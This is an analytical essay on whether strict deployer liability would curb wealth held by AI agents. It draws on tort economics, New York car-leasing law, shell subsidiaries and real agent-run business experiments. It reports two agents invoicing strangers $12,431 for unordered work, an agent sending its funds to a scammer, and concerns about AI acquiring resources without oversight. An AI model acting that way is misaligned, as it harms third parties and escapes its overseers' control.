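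Competition from abroad could weaken the rule further. A rival in a country without deployer liability keeps $60,000 from its unsupervised agent, while the liable company keeps $20,000 from its supervised one. The rival can cut its prices and take business from the liable company. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by applying the rule to any harm that occurs in their country, wherever the deployer is based, but victims might still struggle to collect from a company with no assets there.

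Risk aversion, by contrast, makes companies more likely to supervise an agent. Shavell's model assumes that people treat a 1% chance of losing $5 million as equivalent to a certain loss of $50,000. A company worth $6 million probably wouldn't, because the loss would nearly destroy it, so it might pay for supervision that costs more than the expected loss it prevents. Sykes expects large companies to be less risk-averse because their shareholders own many stocks and bear only a small part of any one loss.

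That reassurance depends on the losses happening separately. Weil and colleagues warn that many AI agents will run on a few companies' models, so a flaw in one model could make many agents fail at once. If a company runs 100 agents, each with an independent 1% chance per year of causing a $5 million loss, it can expect about one such loss a year and budget for it. If the agents all fail together, it will probably go decades without a loss and then face a $500 million bill. The average annual loss is the same, but the company can't spread the cost over time, and its insurer may have thousands of customers with the same problem. This should make both the company and its insurer more cautious, up to the point where the bill exceeds what the company can pay.

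### Car leasing in New York

The closest real example of such a rule may be a 1924 New York law that made a vehicle's owner liable for the negligence of anyone who drove it with the owner's permission. The New York Appellate Division's *Graham v Dunkley* (2008) explains that the common law had generally not done so, and that the aim was to give victims a defendant who could pay. Courts applied the statute to companies that leased out cars for long periods. Koevary explains that these companies counted as owners because they held title to the cars, even though they didn't possess them during the lease.

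A deployer that leaves an agent unsupervised is in a similar position, with title to money that something else controls.

Fifteen other states and the District of Columbia had full or limited versions of the law, according to Insurance Journal's *Federal Law Drives Away Vicarious Liability for Auto Rental Firms* (2005). Industry groups described New York as the only state with no limit on the amount of liability, although *Graham v Dunkley* also lists Maine and Rhode Island. WardsAuto reported a $28 million verdict against JP Morgan Chase after a motorist whose lease the bank had financed drove into another vehicle and killed a baby's parents.

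In 2003 the leasing companies' trade association surveyed its members about vicarious liability claims. Law Journal Newsletters' *Consumer Vehicle Leasing Survey Details Cost of Vicarious Liability* (2003) reported 2,564 New York claims between January 2000 and June 2003, worth $6.67 billion. The newsletter treated at least part of this as money paid out, but the association's own table, reproduced in The Auto Channel's *Vicarious Liability Threatens New York Leasing* (2003), labels the sums "Total Claims". Auto Rental News (2005) put the car rental industry's settlements and jury awards at more than $100 million a year. Rental companies are a different group, but the much smaller figure suggests that claims were a poor guide to payments. The association complained of the "enormity and unpredictability" of the exposure, which sounds more like risk aversion than a calculation of average cost.

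General Motors' finance company stopped leasing in New York in April 2003. Ford's followed three months later and Chrysler's in May 2004, according to F&I and Showroom. Insurance Journal (2004) reported that by July 2004 more than 19 carmakers and every major retail bank in the state had stopped or cut back leasing.

New car and light truck leasing fell by 36% in New York in 2003 and by 18% in the rest of the country, according to industry figures in Claims Journal (2004). New York kept 64 of every 100 leases, about 22% fewer than the 82 it would have kept if it had followed the national trend. F&I and Showroom reports a much larger fall of 75% after General Motors left, perhaps for a different period.

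The figures in Claims Journal come from carmakers and dealers who were campaigning against the law. These groups counted 81,565 customers whom the withdrawal had forced out of leasing, but also 142,656 who still leased and paid an average extra fee of about $525 because of the liability.

The federal Graves Amendment ended the rule for companies that rent or lease vehicles, unless they were negligent themselves or committed a crime. President Bush signed it on 10 August 2005. The same day, DaimlerChrysler, Ford and General Motors announced their return to leasing in New York (Insurance Journal, 2005). About five years later, a rental industry coalition told the Senate Commerce Committee that lessors were offering affordable options in the state.

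The timing is good but not conclusive evidence that liability caused much of the withdrawal, because companies that wanted the law changed had reason to publicize their departure and return promptly. No econometric study seems to separate the law's effect from that of the companies' campaign to change it or the national decline in leasing. The amendment's scope is still expanding. In April 2026 New York's highest court held, by four votes to three, that it also overrides a requirement for rental companies to provide their customers' primary liability insurance, according to Duane Morris' *New York Court of Appeals Holds Graves Amendment Preempts State Primary Insurance* (2026).

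The comparison with AI agents is weakest on supervision. A leasing company couldn't supervise its customers' driving, so it could do little except charge more or withdraw, but a deployer can review its agent's work. The same liability should therefore produce more supervision and fewer withdrawals than it did in New York. However, the New York law applied only when the driver was negligent, whereas strict deployer liability would also cover harm that no reasonable care could have prevented.

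Leasing companies also had an easy way around the law. Law Journal Newsletters pointed out that a finance company had no liability for the same accident if it had sold the customer the car on instalments. Some lessors switched to loans with a large final payment, known as balloon notes, which worked much like leases except that the customer owned the car. The figures on leases therefore don't show that New Yorkers drove less, since many of them probably drove the same cars with loans instead of leases.

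The New York law attached liability to title, and some companies responded by giving up title while the customer kept control. A deployer might likewise put the agent's money into a separate company. The agent could then control as much as before, so strict liability might not limit AI-held wealth.

New York's law covered vehicles used in the state, wherever the lease began, so it also affected companies elsewhere. Insurance Journal reported that companies in states without such laws bought extra insurance in case a customer drove into a state that had one. Others spread the cost of premiums across customers nationwide. A deployer rule based on where the harm occurs might similarly affect foreign companies that want to do business in the country.

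### Whether strict liability would deter too much

Critics of strict liability can object that a deployer pays for all the harm its agent does but receives only part of the benefit. In the case where supervision costs $55,000, the company gives up its agent to avoid losing $5,000 a year. If the agent's prompt payments were worth $20,000 a year to suppliers, the combined gain from using it would be $15,000 a year after expected harm, but the company would still give it up. IMDA's group likewise worried that overly restrictive rules could hold back innovation.

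Leasing companies made the same argument in New York. The carmakers and dealers calculated that their customers had paid an extra $132.5 million in about a year, and the truck rental association said the liability had driven some companies out of business or out of the state.

Defenders of strict liability can answer that companies can often charge for the benefits they provide. If the suppliers gave the distribution company a discount of more than $5,000 for prompt payment, the supervised agent would be worth using. An agent whose users and beneficiaries together won't pay enough to cover its harm probably shouldn't be running. Under negligence the harm would be just as large, but it would fall on people who had no say in the decision.

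The New York figure also overstates the loss. About $57.7 million of the $132.5 million was additional sales tax, which the government could still spend on the public. The rest was higher leasing fees, some of which presumably went to people injured in accidents. Their losses didn't disappear when the Graves Amendment passed. In late 2005 a New York court awarded $21 million to a young Wall Street trader paralysed in an accident involving a rental vehicle. David Cook, a partner in a law firm that acted in the case, told Insurance Journal that without such awards the cost would often fall on victims and eventually on taxpayers, because most drivers lack enough insurance.

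The objection is stronger when victims could have protected themselves. If the wholesaler knows it will receive full compensation whatever happens, it has less reason to back up its customer records. Shavell finds that strict liability always works better with a defence against careless victims. A deployer should therefore be able to avoid or reduce its payment when the victim neglected an obvious precaution.

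Courts may also award damages that exceed the harm, or that vary so much that companies abandon useful activities out of caution. In 1999 Florida tried to address this in car rental by capping recovery at $500,000 for medical bills and lost wages and $100,000 for pain and similar losses, according to testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee. By reducing deployers' risk, similar caps would keep more of them in the market and leave more assets under agents' control.

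Shavell's argument doesn't support excess deterrence, though people who want a barrier to AI-held wealth might welcome some. In his model, an unsupervised agent that earns $60,000 and causes $15,000 of expected harm should keep running if review would cost more than the harm it prevented. To justify stopping that agent, supporters of a barrier would have to show that its control of wealth also harms people in a way for which no court currently awards damages.

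## Why liability does not reach profits earned without harm

If an AI agent pays its bills, keeps its contracts and injures nobody, a court has no harm to award damages for. Its deployer therefore owes nothing under strict liability, however much money the agent controls.

Suppose the distribution company switches to a newer agent. The new agent still adds $60,000 a year to profits, but its chance of causing a $5 million loss is only 0.1% a year. Having an employee review its actions would cut that chance to 0.02% and would still cost $30,000. Under full liability, the company expects to keep $55,000 if it leaves the agent unsupervised and $29,000 if it supervises it. Review would prevent only $4,000 of expected harm for $30,000, so the company doesn't pay for it.

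The same rule made supervision worthwhile for the older agent, whose risk was 1%. If review always removes four-fifths of the risk, the company will pay for it only while the unsupervised risk is above 0.75%, so the barrier weakens as agents get safer.

This matters only to people who want liability to limit accumulation. For preventing accidents it is no defect, because spending $30,000 to avoid $4,000 of harm would be wasteful. An agent with $5,000 that deletes a wholesaler's records may cost its deployer $50,000, while an agent with $10 million that does no damage costs its deployer nothing. A levy on the assets that agents control would charge the owner of the $10 million more, but someone would have to measure control, and liability was attractive because it avoided that difficulty.

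*Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) discusses an example from the security researcher Bruce Schneier, who imagined giving an AI system the world's financial data and laws and telling it to seek the maximum legal profit. Schneier expected it to find loopholes, some too complicated for humans to notice. Kolt thinks sanctions would fail here. He is mainly concerned with sanctions against the agents, but making deployers liable would not solve the problem either, because people cannot sue over losses they never discover. Some of the profit would also come from ordinary competition, and courts rightly award nothing for losses to competitors.

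Kolt prefers agents that treat the law as binding even when nobody would punish a breach, though he doubts that developers can reliably build them. Such agents would be much safer to deal with. But their deployers would seldom owe damages, so liability would do very little to discourage people from giving them money.

### Three ways to own the same fund

If the trading firm's agent earns 30% a year on its $200,000 and harms nobody, the wealth it controls after ten years depends mostly on what the firm does with the profits.

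If the firm withdraws its agent's profits every year, it collects $60,000 a year, or $600,000 over the decade. The agent still controls about $200,000 at the end, and the firm legally owns all of the money. The withdrawals limit AI-held wealth, but liability gives the firm little reason to make them. A victim could claim against everything the firm owns, so moving $60,000 out of the agent's account would not protect that money unless the law confined claims to a separate fund.

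If the firm leaves the profits with the agent and never looks at the account, the fund reaches about $2.76 million after ten years. The firm still has title and could close the account at any time, but the agent decides where the money goes. The calculation assumes constant returns, which is generous, because a trading strategy often earns less as more money goes into it. At 10% a year, the fund would reach about $519,000, and liability would take nothing from it in either case.

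Even an agent that did some harm could accumulate a lot of money. If its expected damages were 2.5% of the fund each year and the firm paid them from it, average growth would fall from 30% to 27.5%, and the fund would reach roughly $2.27 million. The firm would withdraw money only if it wanted to spend it or could earn more than 27.5% elsewhere.

A bigger fund may also let the agent do more damage, which gives the firm more reason to check on it. But if the trading agent's risks matched those of the distribution company's newer agent, a $30,000 reviewer would be worth hiring only once the possible loss exceeded $37.5 million, more than thirteen times what the fund holds after ten years.

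Strict liability could speed up the growth. A lender that can claim against the whole firm should be willing to lend to its agent at a low rate. If the agent borrows another $200,000 at 8% and still earns 30%, its first-year profit after interest rises from $60,000 to $104,000. The firm would bear the loss if the trades went badly, but as long as they go well, its liability guarantees the agent's borrowing for free.

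A firm could also approve every trade without supervising the agent. Suppose an employee has to review 400 proposals in an eight-hour day, which leaves 72 seconds for each. Because the agent is nearly always right, she soon approves them without reading. The firm has title to the fund and controls it on paper, but in practice the agent controls it just as it would if nobody reviewed the trades, because no proposal is ever refused.

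Strict liability has the advantage over negligence of removing a reason for sham review. Under negligence, the firm might show a court its long record of approvals as evidence of care, even if the approvals were an empty procedure. Under strict liability, the record is no defence, and the firm gains from approvals only if they prevent losses. But reading a safe agent's proposals prevents very little harm, so strict liability doesn't give the firm a reason for real review either, and the firm might sensibly dismiss the employee who approves them.

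### Agents that have already had money

Several companies and individuals gave AI agents real money or a business to run in 2025 and 2026. In one of the earliest experiments, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Andon Labs, which tests AI systems, had a Claude agent run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent chose the stock and set the prices. Anthropic reported that the first version lost money, partly because customers talked it into discounts and it sold metal cubes below cost.

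Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that most of the loss-making weeks disappeared with newer models and better tools. The shopkeeping agent still could not pay suppliers itself, so it had to check with a human before each purchase. Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive to impose some discipline, but it approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic noted that the two agents shared many blind spots because they ran on the same model.

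Neither agent objected when an employee proposed a contract fixing the price of onions for January. Another employee then told them that a 1958 American law bans onion futures, and they dropped the plan. A deployer could easily get cheap approvals from a second agent, but it might miss the mistakes that an attentive person would catch.

Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna much more money at Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that opened in April 2026. The founders put $100,000 in an account, gave Luna a debit card and told it to make a profit. After about four months it was down $62,000, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, drawing on New York Times reporting. Rent of $7,500 a month would account for about $30,000 over that time. In September the shop was still losing money, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store*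 (2026).

The agent's authority extends to staff. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that it dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, though only after a reminder of a policy it had written. In Sherwood News' *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*, the agent called itself the shop's owner but also said the shop was "fully owned by Andon Labs Inc." Only the second description matters in law, and it means that Andon Labs bears the losses.

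It is harder to establish how far the agent controls the shop. The agent, Luna, claimed in its post *On Running a Real Business* that it made most of its decisions without human input and that nobody had approved its orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards beforehand. An agent's account of its own independence is weak evidence. Moneywise reported that Andon Labs' staff still approved significant purchases and that the founders had to sign the lease. Luna therefore seems to control ordinary spending but not the largest commitments, and a cautious commercial deployer would probably arrange things the same way.

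Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm, where an agent running on Google's Gemini handles almost everything except making and serving the coffee. By May 2026 the café had made more than $5,700 in sales, but less than $5,000 of its original budget remained, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026). The agent had ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, according to Andon Labs' own account, which Willison highlights in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026). The café owed nobody damages for the eggs because it lost only its own money.

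Bottleneck Labs, a research group, gave its agents more freedom for much shorter periods. It put OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in charge of an existing iPhone app for 24 hours, with $350 to spend. The agent brought in no new revenue and finished with $250.50, and *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* reports a total loss of $447. In a second experiment, the group gave seven leading models $300 each and told them to make as much money as possible. None earned any revenue in 72 hours, and *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports a loss of nearly $3,200, mostly from the cost of running the models.

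Two of the seven agents also sent strangers invoices totalling $12,431 for work nobody had ordered. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices and stopped both agents, one of them after recipients complained publicly, according to etailment's *KI-Agenten* (2026). Anyone who had paid could have demanded the money back, but a recipient who ignored the invoice lost only a few minutes and was unlikely to sue.

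In these experiments the owners bore nearly all the losses without any special rule, so strict deployer liability would have added very little to what they already stood to lose. The risk of those losses had not deterred them from delegating, but they wanted to see what went wrong. A firm that needed the money would probably have stopped sooner, though mainly to protect its own funds.

One agent accumulated wealth after its owner set it up for fun. In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, the owner, who writes online as pashpashpash, described giving the agent a cryptocurrency wallet with $50,000 in it, a social media account and the freedom to do what it liked. Strangers soon created a cryptocurrency in the agent's name, gave the agent 5% of the tokens and arranged for its wallet to receive fees whenever people traded them.

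The agent's software then crashed, and the agent lost its record of the gift. When another stranger asked for about $320, supposedly for an uncle's medical treatment, the agent bought about that much of the token, mistook its whole balance for the new purchase and sent everything. The owner valued the tokens at about $450,000, while the OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) puts the figure at $441,000. The owner found out when people began contacting him.

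By the end of that day, three days after the owner funded it, the wallet held more than $300,000. The publicity had increased trading in the token, which produced more fees. The agent had also hired people around the world for small tasks, such as sitting at the Lincoln Memorial without a phone, and paid them $500 each.

Under strict deployer liability, the owner would apparently have owed nothing. The agent had paid the people it hired, and the recipient of the mistaken transfer was better off. People who bought the token before its price fell would need to show more than a bad investment. The owner's figures may exaggerate the agent's wealth, because selling a large share of a new token at once usually pushes its price down. But even a much smaller gain would show how an unsupervised agent can accumulate money without giving anyone a reason to sue.

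A fund that compounds for ten years is still a projection, because most of these agents lost money. But their failures are poor evidence about later agents, because Anthropic's shop improved considerably within a few months. In its report on the first phase, Anthropic warned that more capable AI systems may eventually have reason to acquire resources without human oversight.

### What a liable owner still contributes

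Supporters of the barrier could accept these examples and still argue that liability keeps a human involved. Somebody has a legal claim to the $2.76 million and will have to pay if the agent causes a disaster, so that person has a reason to monitor the agent.

The trading firm's legal claim to the money is valuable because the firm can withdraw the money, its creditors can pursue the money and the government can tax it. Strict liability would stop the firm from keeping an agent's profits while disowning the agent's debts. But the firm would own the money even if deployers had no liability, because software cannot own property.

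Legal ownership may also be worth little without access to the property. Xu considers it a limitation that a human now holds every agent's bank account or cryptographic keys, and wants agents to pay for their own computing power and electricity from their earnings. If the trading firm's agent had the only key to its coins, a court could confirm that the firm owned them, but the firm could not spend them without recovering the key.

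The argument about disasters is stronger. A 0.1% annual risk of a $5 million bill adds up to about a 1% chance over ten years, which should worry any firm that such a bill could ruin. The firm could install alarms for unusual transfers and make sure that someone can switch the agent off. These measures cost far less than a full-time reviewer. They would also preserve some human control, because the firm could intervene in an emergency and would have practised doing so.

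A firm's safeguards against accidents would not necessarily limit what the agent holds. An alarm for deleted files or payments to unknown suppliers would not go off as ordinary profits build up.

It is also unclear how long owners would keep a power they had no commercial reason to use. The distribution company would give up $26,000 a year by reviewing its newer agent's decisions, and a competitor that skipped the review could charge lower prices. If 100,000 firms each left a fund like the trading firm's alone for ten years, agents would control about $276 billion. Humans would still own all of it, and any owner could take their share back. That would reassure people who mainly fear agents nobody can stop, but not people who want humans to decide how the money is used.

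Even a firm's incentive to watch for disasters depends on how much it could lose. A firm that expects to pay the whole $5 million has good reason to install the alarms. It would have much less reason if it could lose only the $200,000 it gave the agent, plus any profits it had left with the agent.

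## How companies without assets defeat the liability

A firm can limit its losses to the agent's own money by putting the agent in a separate company. Suppose the distribution company does this with its older agent, which had a 1% chance each year of causing a $5 million loss. It sets up a subsidiary, gives it the agent and $200,000, and takes out the profits each year. Under limited liability, a company's owners lose no more than they put into it. If the agent causes the $5 million loss, the subsidiary pays $200,000 and goes bankrupt, and the distribution company owes the victims nothing more.

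The expected payment therefore falls from $50,000 a year to $2,000, which is 1% of $200,000 (ignoring any profits still in the subsidiary's account). The unsupervised agent now earns the distribution company $58,000 a year. An employee who reviewed its actions would still cost $30,000 and would cut the expected payment to $400, leaving $29,600. Supervision, which earned the company $10,000 a year more under full liability, now earns it $28,400 less. The agent is as dangerous as before, but its victims can expect to recover only 4% of their losses.

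### What a poor defendant takes into account

Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof when it has too few reachable assets to pay what a court awards. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Shavell worked out how this changes behaviour. A person with $30,000 will treat an accident that makes him liable for $100,000 exactly like one that makes him liable for $30,000, because he loses everything he has in either case. The earlier condition, that supervision must save more in expected payments than it costs, becomes

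(p₁ − p₂) × min(L, A) > c

where min(L, A) is the smaller of the loss and the deployer's assets. In the example, supervision is worth paying for only if the deployer has more than $3.75 million at stake.

Low assets also encourage people to do dangerous things that they would otherwise avoid. Shavell's example is an electricity company with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars of damage. Similarly, a fully liable company chose not to run the agent that had a 1.5% annual risk and cost $55,000 to supervise. A subsidiary with $200,000 would run it unsupervised, because it would expect to pay only $3,000 a year in damages and make a profit of $57,000. Strict liability's main advantage over negligence was that it discouraged companies from running agents like this one, and that advantage is lost when they can use such a subsidiary.

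Shavell found that as a company's assets shrink, it can stop taking care sooner under strict liability than under negligence. This is because a careful company pays nothing under negligence, while under strict liability care only makes a payment less likely. Suppose the subsidiary holds $3.4 million and its agent has the original 1% risk. Without supervision, it expects to keep $26,000 a year under either rule, assuming a court would call the lack of supervision careless. With supervision, it keeps $30,000 under negligence but expects to keep only $23,200 under strict liability, because it still expects to pay $6,800 for accidents that supervision doesn't prevent. It would therefore supervise the agent only under negligence.

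A company with few assets also has little reason to buy insurance. In Shavell's example, 70% of the premium for $100,000 of cover would pay for losses that a person with only $30,000 could never bear. For the subsidiary with $200,000, full cover at a fair price would cost $50,000 a year, and $48,000 of that, or 96%, would protect only its victims.

Shavell includes vicarious liability among the remedies for defendants too poor to pay damages in full, since an employer may have assets and some control over the work. Strict deployer liability applies that remedy to software that owns nothing, but the remedy fails if the deployer is a company that also owns almost nothing.

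### Ways to keep the deployer poor

An owner with $20 million could split it among 100 companies, each with one agent and $200,000. Agents would then control the whole $20 million, but an accident caused by one of them would normally cost the owner at most $200,000, or 1% of the total. The companies would be cheap to run because each could rent its model and computing power by the month. None would need an office or equipment that a creditor could seize.

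Alternatively, the owner could pay someone without savings to open the agent's accounts in her own name. If the law presumed that the account holder was the deployer, victims would sue her and recover very little. A victim might instead sue the person who actually decided what the agent could do, but identifying that person could cost more than the claim is worth. The arrangement is also risky for the owner, because the account holder could empty the accounts.

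Assets are harder for a victim to reach when they belong to a foreign company. LoPucki explains that a company can incorporate in one country, do business in almost any other, and remain subject to the company law of the first. A victim might win a judgment at home, find nothing there to seize, and have to start again in a foreign court.

Some operators would disappear by moving the money and closing the company before anyone traced the agent. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan propose separating this problem from a lack of assets, though economists have often treated the two as one. The distinction affects the choice of remedy, because higher damages can make up for the claims that a rich deployer escapes but achieve nothing against a company that has only $200,000 and couldn't pay the original award.

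### Two taxis to a company

New York taxi owners used the first of these structures decades ago. The best-known case is the New York Court of Appeals' *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966). A taxi owned by the Seon Cab Corporation had run down and severely injured John Walkovszky. According to his complaint, William Carlton was a shareholder in ten companies, including Seon, each with two taxis. The companies shared finances, supplies, repairs, employees and a garage. Each taxi apparently carried only the $10,000 of liability insurance that the law required.

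Walkovszky's claim relied on the same New York law on owners' liability that later worried car-leasing companies. The law was meant to give victims a defendant who could pay, but the owner in this case was a company with two taxis, both apparently mortgaged. City rules also kept creditors from seizing the valuable taxi licences, known as medallions.

Walkovszky sued all ten companies and also asked the court to hold Carlton personally liable. The court rejected the claim against Carlton, as Walkovszky had presented it, by five votes to two. Judge Fuld wrote that people may form a company specifically to avoid personal liability. Courts can disregard the company to prevent fraud or achieve equity, but not merely because its assets and insurance don't cover the victim's losses. Otherwise, Fuld reasoned, thousands of drivers who each owned one taxi through a company would also be personally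 liable. He wrote that the legislature should raise the compulsory insurance if it was too low.

The court left Walkovszky two ways to reach more money. If the ten companies were fragments of one business, he could claim against the whole fleet, though not against its shareholders. To reach Carlton's own assets, he would have to show that Carlton was running the business for himself, for example by moving personal money in and out of the companies whenever it suited him. Walkovszky amended his complaint to allege that Carlton and the other owners had run the fleet in their individual capacities. In 1968 the New York Appellate Division voted four to one to let the amended complaint proceed, without deciding whether the allegation was true.

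Judge Keating, who dissented in 1966, would have held the shareholders liable. He thought they had deliberately given the companies too little capital and continually drained out the income to avoid paying for accidents that were bound to happen. He would have spared owners whose companies couldn't afford more insurance or had run into financial trouble.

The distribution company's subsidiary also pays out its income every year. The majority noted that a victim who wins a judgment against a company can try to recover dividends the company wrongfully paid. But a dividend is usually lawful if the company can pay its debts at the time, and the subsidiary has no large debts until the agent causes an accident, so a victim probably could not recover the earlier dividends.

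A claim against the whole fleet would let victims of AI agents recover more, but it would often not be enough to change the owner's behaviour. If the distribution company had ten such subsidiaries, a victim could recover up to $2 million instead of $200,000. Review would then reduce each agent's expected payments by $16,000 a year, which is still less than the $30,000 a reviewer costs.

In *Teller v. Clear Service Co* (New York Supreme Court, 1958), a family had a much larger fleet than Carlton's, split among 150 companies with two taxis each. Instead of buying insurance, the family filed bonds that guaranteed up to $5,000 for one injured person and $10,000 for several. The court thought it clear that the family wanted to limit each victim to the bond and the two taxis of the company responsible.

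The majority's reasoning in *Walkovszky* creates a bad incentive for people who own AI agents through a company to leave the agents unsupervised. If an owner keeps stepping in to direct the agent, or moves money around to help it, victims can use this as evidence that the business is really his own. They have much less evidence if he keeps tidy accounts and leaves every decision to the agent.

### Who can ask for a guarantee

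Limited liability does less harm to people who choose to deal with the company. Suppose the trading firm puts its agent into a company with $20,000, and the agent tries to sign the $90,000 contract for computing time. A sensible supplier would ask for payment in advance or a guarantee from the trading firm. An online lender could also charge more interest, take security over the company's assets, or bar the company from paying dividends until it repays the loan.

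If the trading firm guarantees the agent's debt, it is liable without any special rule and has a reason to check what the agent borrows. If it refuses, the agent has trouble getting credit. Either result serves the purpose of the barrier reasonably well. The protection is weaker for small sellers, because an agent can place a great many $40 orders and sellers don't ask for a parent company's guarantee on orders that small.

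The wholesaler whose customer records the agent deletes had no chance to ask. Walkovszky also had no practical way to inspect Seon's accounts before its taxi hit him. Some victims have a contract with the company but bargain over a different risk from the one that harms them. The distribution company's suppliers might insist on a guarantee that it will pay their bills but not think to ask who would pay if its agent spread malicious software to their computers.

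Lenders can even protect themselves at the victims' expense. If the $200,000 subsidiary borrows $150,000, pays that money to its owner, and pledges all its assets to the lender, the lender normally has first claim on them. Accident victims would then share the remaining $50,000. In the supervision example, that would cut the owner's expected loss from accidents to about $500 a year.

### Companies that software controls

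LoPucki examines companies that nobody can hold to account because software makes all their decisions. Bayern had proposed that a person could create one by putting software in charge of an American limited liability company and then withdrawing, leaving it with no members or with another such company as its only member. LoPucki argues that these "algorithmic entities" would have their greatest advantage in crime. They have no bodies, so the police couldn't arrest them, and the threat of death or capture wouldn't deter them. They could also copy themselves and sacrifice a copy when useful.

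LoPucki suggests that the person who sets up an algorithmic entity could also program it to send her its surplus funds, even though by his definition she would no longer own or control it. This would protect her unusually well from liability, because a victim who traced the payments to her would have shown that she benefited, but not that she was the deployer at the time of the accident.

LoPucki expects governments to do little about this because many of them earn money by selling company charters. In 2005 these sales provided more than a quarter of Delaware's revenue. A company can choose the place with the fewest requirements and move if the rules change, so a state that insisted on human control or minimum capital could lose customers to other states. LoPucki predicts that this competition will push governments towards no meaningful regulation. Consistent with his prediction, Shavell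 noted in 1986 that American states typically required no minimum capital, and that some had repealed even nominal requirements of $200 to $1,000.

The argument about fear seems less important for damages than for crime. The threat of a $5 million judgment doesn't deter a human-owned company with $200,000 either, because deterrence depends on how much the owner stands to lose. Putting software in control makes a difference only if it removes people who would otherwise worry about prison or their reputations. An algorithmic entity that keeps its earnings also doesn't stay judgment-proof. If it accumulates $2.76 million, like the trading firm's agent in the ten-year example, creditors can pursue that money. To hold a lot of wealth and still have little to lose, software would have to spread the money across many companies or hide it.

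In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, Bayern (2019) leaves the dangers that LoPucki describes for another time and mainly answers Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who argued that courts would refuse to recognise such companies. Bayern replies that company law already permits them, and that only one state would have to agree, since other states generally defer to the state where a company was formed on how it governs itself.

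He adds that a ban on companies without members would be easy to avoid. Someone could pay 1,000 scattered strangers a small sum each to become members, and require 990 of them to agree to any change in the rules. To be safe, the founder could pay 20 of them to vote against everything. The strangers would know that they risked almost nothing, because their liability would be limited. A court looking for the deployer among them would find no one who controlled the agent or had much money at stake.

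Bayern's reply makes LoPucki's concern about charter competition more serious, because one permissive state is enough for both arguments. But Bayern also points out that these companies remain subject to outside regulation and lawsuits. Software that didn't know how to hire a lawyer might lose by default. A state that can't control how a Delaware company governs itself can still decide what counts as a tort within its own borders, and it could define the deployer to include whoever set up the agent or receives its profits. Charter competition is therefore a weaker obstacle to holding the people around these companies liable than to keeping software out of companies.

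### Groups that never formed a company

Some people have put pooled money under the control of software without forming a company. In a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), holders of a digital token typically vote on how the group's software should handle its money. Two federal cases in California tested who is legally responsible for such a group.

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the American derivatives regulator, sued Ooki DAO in 2022 over a cryptocurrency trading platform. Its founders had transferred the platform from their company to the DAO, and the regulator alleged that they hoped to put it beyond the reach of the law. The court held that the regulator could sue the DAO as an unincorporated association. Nobody appeared in court for the DAO, and in June 2023 the court ordered it to pay a penalty of $643,542. The judgment was against the DAO, so it didn't settle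 whether individual token holders had to pay.

*Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024) came closer to individual liability. An investor who had lost money on Lido's tokens sued the group and several of its large backers. The judge allowed him to argue that Lido DAO was a general partnership and that three investment firms were partners in it. Such partners have unlimited personal liability for the partnership's debts. The judge was ruling early in the case on the investor's allegations and did not find that the firms owed him money.

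Groups can respond by adopting a legal form with limited liability. Such forms have spread, but the rulings alone don't explain why. Wyoming began letting DAOs register as limited liability companies in July 2021, more than a year before the regulator sued Ooki. In March 2024, after the Ooki judgment but eight months before the Lido ruling, it passed a law creating another form, for nonprofit DAOs. The Ooki case may have added to the demand for the second law, and both cases give existing groups a reason to register. But lawyers had warned about partnership liability for years, and Wyoming was already competing for the business. If strict liability made people who deploy agents want similar protection, they could expect some state to offer it.

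### Evidence from hazardous industries

Industrial firms have faced the same choice between reducing a risk and moving it into a company that can't pay. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied dangers such as workplace exposures that cause disease many years later. The damages can be enormous, and the delay gives a firm time to avoid them by moving the dangerous work to a separate small company. Ringleb and Wiggins compared the growth of small companies across industries with different levels of risk, after changes in the early 1970s had increased the threat of liability. They estimated that the wish to avoid liability had increased the number of small corporations in the American economy by roughly 20% between 1967 and 1980.

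That is a large effect, though firms also contract work out to save money or avoid unions, and these motives are hard to separate in figures for whole industries. The delay matters too. When an AI agent deletes a company's records, the victim usually notices within days, so the deployer has less time to wind up its affairs, but it also needs less because it can empty an account in minutes.

*Accidents Waiting to Happen* compared American states, and changes over time, in whether clean-up laws held polluters strictly liable. It found that strict liability reduced both the number and the severity of accidental releases. This result depended on accounting for reverse causation, since a state with many spills may be more likely to adopt a strict law. The effects differed with firm size. Small firms, partly sheltered from liability, may have specialised in riskier processes, though their number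 had not necessarily grown. Strict liability can therefore reduce accidents in an industry even when some of its firms can avoid paying.

The best evidence on parent companies comes from *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel 2020). Under the federal Superfund law, the government can make polluters pay to clean up toxic sites. Cleanup costs an average of about $43 million for sites on the government's priority list. Before 1998, some federal appeals courts held a parent company liable for an insolvent subsidiary's site if the parent controlled the subsidiary or could have controlled it. In *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court rejected those tests and held that a parent is liable as an operator only if it operated the polluting facility itself.

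The decision changed the law in some parts of the country but not in others, where courts already used a narrow test. Akey and Appel therefore compared plants in the two groups of areas before and after the ruling. Their data covered 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 plants each, and they compared plants that had the same parent or used the same chemicals. In the five years after *Bestfoods*, plants whose parents had gained protection increased their toxic ground pollution by 5–9% relative to the others.

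The plants made 15–17% fewer pollution-reducing changes to their production processes, such as modifying equipment. They did not produce measurably more or employ more people. The increase in pollution was concentrated in subsidiaries with weaker finances, whose parents were most likely to have to pay under the old rule. The plants' choice closely resembles the one in the worked example, where the subsidiary keeps its agent running and saves the cost of the reviewer.

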